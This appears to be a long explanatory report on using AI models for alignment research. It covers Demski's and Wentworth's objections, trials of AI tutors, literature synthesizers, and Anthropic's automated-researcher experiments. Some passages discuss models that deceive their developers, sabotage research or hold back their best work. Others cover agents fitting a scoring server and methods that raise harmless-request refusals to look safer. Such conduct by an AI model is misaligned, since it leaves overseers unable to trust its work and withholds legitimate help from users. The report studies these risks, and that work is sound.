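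One commenter replied that a model that produces slop is not very good. Its ideas for more powerful AI should be as flawed as its ideas for alignment, so it couldn't lead anyone to superintelligence. Demski answered that a company can quickly test whether a change makes a model more capable and discard the changes that don't. It can't as easily test whether a change will cause trouble several generations later, so mistakes about long-term effects are more likely to remain. The commenter had already granted that people can build superintelligence by trial and error but can't safely align it that way. The commenter still thought a model that says "I don't know" has failed at alignment as much as one that produces slop. Demski thought "I don't know" was a much better answer, because a company that heard it might stop.

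Demski's complaint about proofs is already dated, because models now solve open problems in mathematics. He had also suggested a remedy, asking the model for a version of the proof that a computer can check. Conceptual research has no equivalent check. In 2026 the alignment researcher Seth Herd told Transformer that models were still better at saying things that sound right than things that are right. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 had found glaring problems that the model didn't mention but identified immediately when asked. That is mildly encouraging, because a second model could ask. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, thinks training discourages models from pointing out flaws in their own work. A second copy may also miss the same problems as the first.

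### Asking for work that one cannot judge

John Wentworth, who called for distillers in 2022, makes a different objection in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He thinks the main limit is the person giving the instructions. A client who knows nothing about geometry might ask an expert for seven lines on a sheet of paper, each perpendicular to all the others. A good expert will explain that this is impossible, but the client may not understand and may prefer another expert who promises to do it.

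In alignment, Wentworth expects such a client to ask the wrong question, misunderstand the answer and not realise that anything has gone wrong. The last mistake is the most serious because people usually improve a product by seeing what fails and fixing it, which doesn't work if they can't see the failure. Better software could prevent some misunderstandings, but its designer would need to know which ones to expect.

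Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more about alignment, especially the problems that will arise with systems smarter than people. Even partial understanding should help. If he is right, researchers have to use models to learn about alignment before they use them for much of the reasoning. A researcher who has learned why the known strategies for eliciting latent knowledge fail can at least recognise one of them when a model proposes it under a new name. But Wentworth doubts that anyone will soon be a real expert on aligning much smarter systems.

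The standard reply, from Leike, is that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. People regularly hire accountants and programmers to do things they couldn't do themselves. A reviewer of Wentworth's post adds that if checking were as hard as inventing, someone who solved alignment would be no more likely to convince the field than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer thinks outsourcing could achieve something if people move one step at a time, spend a lot of time on each proposal and guard against deception.

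The rarer good ideas are, the easier checking has to be. Suppose a model produces a million ideas, of which one in a thousand is good, and a reviewer recognises all the good ones but also approves 1% of the bad ones. The reviewer then approves 1,000 good ideas and 9,990 bad ones, so only 9% of the approved ideas are good. Asking the model for more ideas doesn't change this proportion. For 90% of the approved ideas to be good, the reviewer could approve only about one in every 9,000 bad ideas. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large supply of ideas needs very accurate reviewers. An experiment can sometimes be that accurate, but a person reading a philosophical argument probably can't.

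### Speeding up AI development as well

Demski proposed reducing slop by improving models' reasoning, so that their answers reflect the limits of their knowledge and rely on valid arguments rather than merely convincing ones. He thought safety researchers might have to work on this even though it would also make AI more capable.

Improving models' conceptual reasoning early could also make it safer to hand work over to them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) assumes that people will eventually have to leave most decisions about AI risk to AI systems, and argues that this is safest with systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. If models got better at conceptual reasoning early, a company could use a weaker model for the job, and that model would be less able to deceive the company.

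Critics of this approach warn that better conceptual reasoning would speed up AI development too. Models are unreliable wherever there is no clear right answer, which holds back ordinary AI research as well as alignment. A technique that made them more reliable in philosophy would probably work in other fields too. For example, asking models to think step by step seemed a harmless way to improve their answers, but it contributed to the reasoning models that companies now sell.

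Suppose a new technique makes models useful for alignment six months earlier and dangerous two months earlier. The period between those dates, when researchers have help and face no great danger, grows by four months. If both dates move by the same amount, that period stays the same length. Either way, faster AI development leaves less time for everything that better models can't speed up, such as negotiating a treaty. Nobody knows how to measure in advance how far either date will move.

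Carlsmith is less worried, because companies already spend so much on making AI more capable that safety researchers can add little. But if a few safety researchers can greatly improve conceptual reasoning because companies have neglected it, their work might also speed up AI development more than their numbers suggest. Carlsmith also notes that people can make more use of the models they have without speeding up the development of better ones. The critics add that a lack of skill may not be what prevents people from handing alignment research over to AI models. Companies will probably train better reasoning into their models anyway, but nobody yet knows how to make a model trustworthy enough to do alignment research without supervision.

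### Too capable to trust

Some people doubt that an alignment MVP can be both useful and safe. They argue that to solve alignment, a model would have to do the equivalent of years of thinking about AI systems' goals and how they go wrong. It would almost certainly notice that its own goals differ from its developers', and if it was that good at research, it might also be able to take control. On this view, there is little or no range of capability in which a model could solve the problem and still be safe to use, and companies in a race would quickly move beyond any such range.

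Researchers who work on controlling untrusted AI reply that they expect such a model to know it is misaligned, but think they can still get useful work out of it.

Carlsmith questions whether the model would be misaligned. A model can design an experiment without sharing the field's long-term goal, and a model with no long-term goals has much less reason to deceive anyone. He also thinks the first models capable of this research may be similar to those of 2025, which he considered unlikely to be plotting against their developers. The similarity becomes less likely the longer such models take to arrive and the more their training changes.

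If the first capable models turn out to be deceptive, Carlsmith would prefer to look for another plan. He says that getting research from them would be frightening, and that people should do it only until they develop models they can trust. The people using the models would need to catch deliberate sabotage as well as honest mistakes, and notice when a model was holding back its best work. He is more hopeful about this for empirical research than for conceptual research, where a reviewer who can't run a test might be unable to tell a sabotaged argument from a sound one.

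## Do AI tutors and literature tools leave people knowing more?

A student with a chatbot can hand in correct answers without learning anything, so evidence that AI helps people learn has to come from tests they take without it. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes an experiment that University of Pennsylvania researchers ran in Turkey in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand students in grades nine to 11. After a teacher had gone over a maths topic, some classes practised with ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the test than students without AI.

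The ChatGPT users didn't realize they had learned less, and the students with the hint-giving tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the test. So a researcher's feeling that a model has made a hard paper clear is weak evidence that they understand it. Some of the harm may have come from ChatGPT's mistakes, since in 2023 it got only half of the practice problems right. But students often just asked for the answer, and a more accurate model makes that more tempting.

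*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, November 2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. In those 52, students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

Many studies can't settle this question because students who use an AI tutor more may differ in other ways from those who use it less. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona school district where 6,000 middle-school students had access to a maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less. But they may also have been keener on maths, in which case they would have scored higher even without Goblins. Random assignment avoids this problem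 because keen students are about equally likely to end up in either group.

### Three trials that disagree

Trials use different tests, so researchers usually report effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students score within one SD of the average, and a gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. One SD is a smaller difference in knowledge when the students in a group all know about the same amount, so equal effects in two trials don't necessarily mean that students learned the same amount.

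The most encouraging of three large results from 2026 comes from a trial in Sierra Leone by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms. In each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that mostly asks leading questions, in two of the four weekly lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked through it in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

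Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.258 SD more than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. The true effect could therefore be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. For students who used Gemini for at least 12 hours, the team estimated a gain of 0.380 SD. This is roughly the overall gain divided by 0.69, the share of students who reached 12 hours, which assumes that the entire effect came from them. If students with fewer hours also learned something from Gemini, the figure is too high.

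Stronger students benefited more. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for each SD a student started above the average. A student who started one SD above the average would gain about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below it would gain about 0.06 SD.

The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the devices, the pair work and the discussion. Google's team attributes the gain to the whole approach and calls the teachers' role essential.

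Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, seems to have added little in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*). Students who were behind in maths already had daily remedial sessions, and the researchers randomly selected some of them to use Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, together with Khanmigo, which coached them without giving answers. Their maths improved by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and the estimate for a full year of active participation was 0.14 SD. Khan Academy produces similar gains without an AI tutor. Nearly all the students tried Khanmigo, but they used it infrequently and rarely discussed maths with it. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students.

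The third trial found that students with access to an AI tutor got lower grades. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an assistant to their course website. It ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered questions using course materials the instructor had selected. In courses taught by instructors from both groups, students with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

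| Trial | Use of the tutor | Outcome | Effect | Where a middle student would end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | Independent maths test | +0.26 SD | 60th percentile |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Nearly all tried it, few used it much | Maths achievement | +0.06 to +0.08 SD | 52nd to 53rd percentile |
| Liu and colleagues | About 15% used it at least once | Final course grade | −0.37 SD | 36th percentile |

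### What might explain the disagreement

The most obvious difference is how much the students used the tutor. In Sierra Leone they used it because it was that day's lesson. In Tennessee and Maryland it was optional, and students usually ignore educational software. Barshay calls this the "five-percent problem", after the rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use such a tool as directed. LA School Report describes another study in which students were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI tutor but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found that support from a person increased students' engagement with an AI tutor.

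Low use can explain a small effect, as in Tennessee, but not the large fall in grades in Maryland. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian article on the Maryland trial, reports a loss of 2.88 points out of 100 across all courses. If only the 15% of students who opened the assistant lost points, they would have lost about 20 each, which is hard to believe because about 40% of them opened it for only one session.

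In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) therefore thinks one could reasonably dismiss the result. He also objects to the word "tutoring", because the assistant gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had it set to guide students instead at the end of the term. About 74% of requests asked for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

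Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, suggests another way access could have lowered grades. She told Maryland Today (*Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI*, 2026) that students may have taken the official assistant as a sign that AI was acceptable and turned to other AI tools. If so, the trial measured the effect of an instructor's apparent permission more than the effect of a tutor. The lower grades could also be due to chance, because the university assigned instructors, not individual students, to the two groups, and with 15 instructors in each, a few strict markers could shift the average.

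A later trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), avoided several of these weaknesses. It tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes. The outcome was the score on an exam where students couldn't use AI, typically on paper and under supervision. The analysis measured how each class's scores had changed from past results, then compared the changes in classes with and without AI, so an instructor who always marks strictly wouldn't distort the comparison. Students in the AI classes gained 0.32 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59.

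Better models probably account for some of the difference between trials, since Sierra Leone's students had Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3.0 Pro. But Harvard got a good result with the models available in autumn 2023. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that 194 physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor and one in an active-learning class, where students work on problems together. The teaching team had written detailed instructions for the tutor for each lesson. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class.

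The Harvard trial also measured time, which most of the others did not. The typical student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 in class, and learned more than twice as much, or at least 2.4 times as much per minute. Of the results in these trials, this comes closest to being evidence for the threefold speed-up in learning assumed in the first section's invented example, but the subject was introductory physics and students took the test straight after the lesson.

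### Studying alone with a general-purpose model

A researcher reading an unfamiliar paper usually has no instructor or purpose-built tutor. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) studied a setting closer to this. Under supervision, 211 undergraduates were asked to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay on it, and some were allowed to use ordinary AI tools. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 SD higher on knowledge tests taken without it, and they kept this advantage a week later. The quality of the essays, which was used to measure higher-order skills, changed little.

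Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a textbook passage to study for an exam that paid them for good answers. Students who also had an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those without one. Those who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to read the passage by themselves first.

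Free access to a model helped students learn in both experiments but hurt learning in Turkey. The students Fischer and colleagues paid wanted to do well in the exam, and getting the tutor to do work for them would not have helped. In Turkey, the immediate task was a set of practice problems, which ChatGPT could solve for the students. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Contractor and Reyes's students also had work they could hand over to the model, and they still learned more. The students' age, the subject and the quality of the model may all have mattered.

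*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students, mostly aged 18 to 23, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring while they prepared for the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school. Students gained about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. The study tested each AI tutor separately without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few tutors' good results might be due to luck.

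In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM team and Eedi, a maths platform, report an experiment with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Students who had chatted with the AI solved 66.2% of new problems, compared with 60.7% for students with human tutors. Expert tutors supervised the AI and could revise its messages, so the experiment tested the model and a person together.

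University of Cambridge researchers think people are still better than AI tutors at working out what a learner has misunderstood. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) describes their experiment, in which 149 students aged 16 to 18 attempted maths problems they had not been taught to solve. About 19% of those with an AI tutor felt stressed afterwards, compared with 6% with a human tutor and 32% with only a search engine. The AI tutor kept students working but did little to make the problems feel easier.

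The Cambridge team measured effort and stress in a single session with Khanmigo Lite, but didn't measure lasting knowledge. The stronger models of late 2026 may be better at finding a learner's misunderstanding. Learners who struggle more may also remember more, so stress by itself doesn't show that the AI taught badly.

### Finishing the work without learning how to do it

New alignment researchers learn much of their job by running experiments, finding out why they failed and trying again. A model can now do most of this, so people may get results without learning how to produce them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tests this possibility.

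Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked several dozen programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once that none of them knew. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts and on reading and debugging code that used it.

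The programmers without the assistant averaged 67% on the quiz, and those with it averaged 50%. The difference is about 0.74 SD, enough to move a middle-ranking programmer to the 23rd percentile, and it was largest on the debugging questions. Those with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. They saved so little time partly because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

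Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Some people handed over all the coding, some asked a few questions at first and gradually handed over the rest, and some left the assistant to find and fix their bugs. All three groups averaged below 40%.

Programmers who used the assistant in any of three other ways averaged 65% or more, about the same as those without it. Some had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result. Some asked for an explanation along with each piece of code. The rest asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and dealt with their own errors. This last group finished sooner than everyone except the people who handed over everything.

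Each of these groups had only a few people, and they chose how they worked, so those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that having an assistant available reduced learning than that asking conceptual questions would prevent this for everyone. It also covered only about an hour of work, and people may ask better questions once they know they will need a skill for years.

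Longer studies have a different problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored far higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But exams and assignments also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't show how much AI reduced learning.

Someone still has to notice when an experiment measures the wrong thing, even if a model writes the code, as Claude mostly does for Anthropic's alignment team, and nobody needs to master the library. Debugging is the closest skill on the quiz to that, and it is where the assistant's users fell furthest behind. A programme that lets newcomers hand over their experiments to a model might finish more projects but train fewer people who can tell whether those projects are sound.

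Structured practice may reduce the loss. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students, some of whom had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. This rule alone didn't improve their scores on a later test. Students whose routine included an AI tutor did best, but their gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material they had practised.

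People who explain things to others can also rely on AI too much. In another Turkish experiment, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students, half of the teachers got a ChatGPT-based assistant for ten weeks and mostly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* says that their students found the classes less enjoyable and less interesting. Average achievement didn't change, but it fell among students of teachers who were weaker to start with. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that better teachers revise what the AI writes and weaker ones use it as it is. The same could happen when beginners use a model to write up other people's alignment research, since they are the least able to improve its draft.

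### How accurate literature synthesizers are

For a working researcher, a common form of teaching use is to ask what the literature says about a question. A model that answers from memory may cite papers that don't exist. Asai and colleagues (2026) built OpenScholar to avoid this and described it in *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models*. It works in several steps:

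1. It compares the question with passages from 45 million open-access papers and picks out those closest in meaning. It also searches for papers by keyword.
2. A second model reads each of these passages together with the question and ranks them by how useful they are.
3. The main model writes a draft from the best passages, with a citation for each claim.
4. The model criticises its own draft, for example for leaving out a line of research, searches again if necessary, and revises.
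5. Finally, it checks that the cited passages support the claims and adds citations where they are missing.

Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on questions from experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. When GPT-4o ran without the search system, 78% to 90% of its citations were fake. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. The experts preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by other experts 51% of the time when it ran on a small open model and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o's unaided answers to the expert-written ones 32% of the time.

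The experts liked the system's answers mainly for their wider coverage. That is good in a summary, but the experts already knew the subjects. Nobody tested whether newcomers understood a subject after reading the summary, or whether they understood it as well as people who had read the papers.

The figure of 78–90% applies to an old model working from memory. Models of late 2026 can look papers up, so we shouldn't expect a similar rate from them. An invented paper is also easier to catch than a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it, because a program can check whether a paper exists.

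Even a low error rate leaves a lot of checking. Suppose a summary contains 40 cited claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is then only 13%. At 99% accuracy it is 67%. A reader who wants to be sure has to check every claim, because the wrong ones look like the rest, and this takes more than three hours at five minutes per claim. A few errors hardly matter to someone deciding what to read next, but a false claim that nobody has tried a project could lead a researcher to waste six months on it.

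OpenScholar's library contains only papers. A synthesizer for alignment would also have to include forum posts and judge how reliable they are, since they haven't been peer reviewed and some of their authors have later changed their minds. Results from biomedicine can't show how well it would judge those posts.

### From classrooms to alignment programmes

Several organisations train newcomers to alignment. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, ARENA teaches the programming and machine-learning skills the research requires, and MATS pairs fellows with experienced mentors. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions, has offered a chatbot that retrieves passages from alignment writing and cites them. No published trial appears to have tested whether people in these programmes, or users of the chatbot, learn more with an AI tutor than without one.

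Some of the evidence from elsewhere is encouraging for people who apply for competitive fellowships, because they want to learn and low use was the main obstacle in schools. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student, but that most students didn't use it that way. The Hechinger Report describes an AI tutor that did well with Taiwanese volunteers in an optional programming course, many of them highly motivated and already able to code. That trial compared a version that adjusted the difficulty of the problems to each student with one that didn't, so it didn't measure how much either version added to ordinary study. Stronger students in Sierra Leone also gained more, but results from 13-year-olds there may not apply to people with physics degrees.

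The difference in subject matter is a larger obstacle to applying these results to alignment research. All of these trials taught material with answers that somebody could mark, and the hint-giving tutor in Turkey even came supplied with the correct solutions. Nobody can supply the correct answer to a question such as whether a new strategy for eliciting latent knowledge has a flaw. If a tutor explained the strategy wrongly, a newcomer would learn the mistake and couldn't easily detect it. The results should carry over best to the settled parts of the field, such as the mathematics behind infra-Bayesianism or the standard methods of interpretability, and to the programming that ARENA teaches.

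These results carry over less well to research taste. The closest these trials came to measuring it was the essay in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, where scores hardly changed while knowledge improved. A single session may be too short to improve anyone's judgement, with or without AI, so this isn't evidence that a model can't teach judgement over several months.

Motivation may also work against learning in a fellowship. Like Shen and Tamkin's programmers, fellows have a task to finish and an assistant that can finish it. They have a few months to produce a project that will help them get a job or a grant, so an ambitious fellow has more reason than a bored school student to let the model do the work.

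## How good is alignment research done by AI?

Research ideas are hard to judge before anyone has tried them, so the best evidence about using AI for reasoning comes from studies that carried out a model's proposals. In the early studies, people did this work. By 2026 agents could do it themselves, and Anthropic ran two large experiments in which agents did alignment research from the first idea to the final score.

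### Ideas before and after someone tries them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), the first large test of AI research ideas, compared an AI system with 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. The system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked up papers on a topic, generated 4,000 ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the roughly 5% that remained. A model then rewrote all the human and AI ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible, though the study was too small to confirm the difference in feasibility.

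Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the earlier study. Each got a human or an AI idea at random, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from a human or an AI. The table shows the average scores out of ten before and after the ideas were carried out.

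| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. Poorer work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the larger drop. The people who worked on them spent less time, 94 hours on average compared with 113, but reviewers rated their code just as highly and thought they had followed the original idea about as closely.

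For the most part, an idea's score before the work began only weakly predicted its score afterwards. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting even tended to turn out less exciting than the other AI ideas. This is a problem for Jan Leike's early hope that people could get good research from a model by having it generate many ideas and picking the best. Experienced reviewers couldn't reliably pick the best ideas from written proposals, so the plan depends on experiments that take few enough resources to run on many ideas.

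### What newer models' ideas are like

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) tested models much newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now well over two years old. It measured how much help from hints each model needed to arrive at the central idea of a recent paper. The model asks a multiple-choice question about the idea, such as which field it belongs to, and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which has a summary of the paper, picks the right answer. If the first model gave that answer a probability of *p*, the hint counts as −log₂ *p* bits. A hint therefore counts as one bit if the probability was 1/2, and three bits if it was 1/8.

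A model that needs few bits of hints to produce an idea was already close to having it. Wen, Ma and Liang proved that if a model needs *K* bits on average, its probability of producing the idea without hints is at least 2⁻ᴷ. They tested models on 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with a median of 69.9 bits, and GLM 5.3, an open model, needed 102.4.

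Seventy bits means that the chance of hitting on one particular paper, out of all the good papers somebody might write, is at least one in a billion trillion. A person would also need many hints to guess next month's most popular paper, so the measure is better for comparing models than for deciding whether they can do research. Variety helps, because some models were much closer than others to particular ideas. Choosing at random among three leading models reduced the median to 55.8 bits.

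Models may still be weakest at producing varied ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) examines whether models' ideas, taken together, are distributed like the ideas in human papers. *IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of ideas that models and people developed from the same earlier work. The models mostly proposed ways to connect and combine what already existed, while people found gaps and filled them in far more varied ways. A narrow range matters less if agents can quickly test their ideas and drop the ones that fail.

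Early in 2026, agents were still unreliable at research. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five well-regarded papers, removed the method each had introduced, and asked agents to find a method that beat the older ones. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the original paper's method. Common problems included impatience, poor use of time and too much confidence in weak ideas. Each run lasted no more than a day and had a budget of $10 to $20. Two months later, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents had much more time and money.

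### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to train models smarter than themselves, using feedback that contains mistakes the models wouldn't make. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called *weak-to-strong supervision*, by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the student had four billion. The teacher compared pairs of chat replies and labelled one reply in each pair as better. The agents had to find a way to train the student on these unreliable labels so that it judged replies as well as possible.

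They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher judges 60% of pairs correctly, and a student trained on correct labels judges 80% correctly. If a new method gets the student to 65% using only the teacher's labels, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

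Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five more days. In the invented example, these scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing power to train the models. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh as much. The agents were also free to try anything, not just tune known methods.

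Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for exchanging findings, a place to share code, and a server that returned a PGR for any method it submitted. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail. One very simple method, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. A stranger method, which scored 0.75, checked whether examples that the student represented similarly inside its network had the same label from the teacher. A label that didn't match its neighbours was more likely to be a mistake, so the method used these comparisons, along with other signals, to choose which half of the examples to keep.

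The agents could submit as many methods as they liked and see the score each time, so some of their success may have come from fitting that particular test. Tests on new problems are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that on these tests the agents' best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. That method relied on the student's own guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

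The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but the full write-up identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports in its headline that the results "vanished in production".

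That is too much to conclude from one attempt with one method. Wen and colleagues think they may not have got a clear enough signal from the larger model, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two replies, without letting it reason first. But they warn that their agents tend to find tricks that suit a particular model and dataset. The transfer tests support this, since even the best method recovered only half as much of the gap on code as on maths.

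### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment gave agents several tests to satisfy at once, which makes such tricks less useful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into helping with something harmful). This is empirical research in Carlsmith's sense, and all of its tasks are crisp.

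For each failure, four "librarian" agents first wrote a shared survey of earlier research. Then five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. Read the survey and the results so far, search for more papers, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper explaining the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to another model, which checks that it follows the rules.
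4. Use the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and post its score on a forum.

The rules prohibited copying answers from a stronger model or training on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The average was a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root, so one poor result lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A method that closes 80%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of only 36%. If a method closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

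*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Anthropic's own version of the paper, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gives the results for each failure. The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success. It was 67% for jailbreaks and 82% for deception.

Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten failures, the model trained with the highest-scoring method did better on this benchmark than the untrained model. The improvement remained when the team applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The team also used Petri, an automated audit in which one model talks to another and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Models trained with the agents' methods behaved better than untrained ones in almost every comparison.

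Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and did worse than no training on the other.

Even with several benchmarks, a better score didn't always mean a safer model. For two failures, the team audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, using a scale where 10 is the worst behaviour. The untrained model scored 7.5 on deception, compared with 5.4 for a method from the middle of the leaderboard and 5.7 for the winner. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard, and the rest of the search added little. But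 the team audited only a handful of methods, so the gains at the top may have been too small to detect.

The training also made the models worse at following detailed instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues would have rejected a method only for a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points, because smaller drops were within the margin of error. Their check could rule out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

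Checking whether a method makes a model refuse more harmless requests matters because a model that refuses more can look much safer without being better aligned. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents tried to fix ten failures together. The highest-scoring method got 48.0, but the team rejected it because it had increased refusals of harmless requests. The best acceptable method got 21.6.

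A test on an Anthropic model gave a more encouraging result than April's. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples in 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

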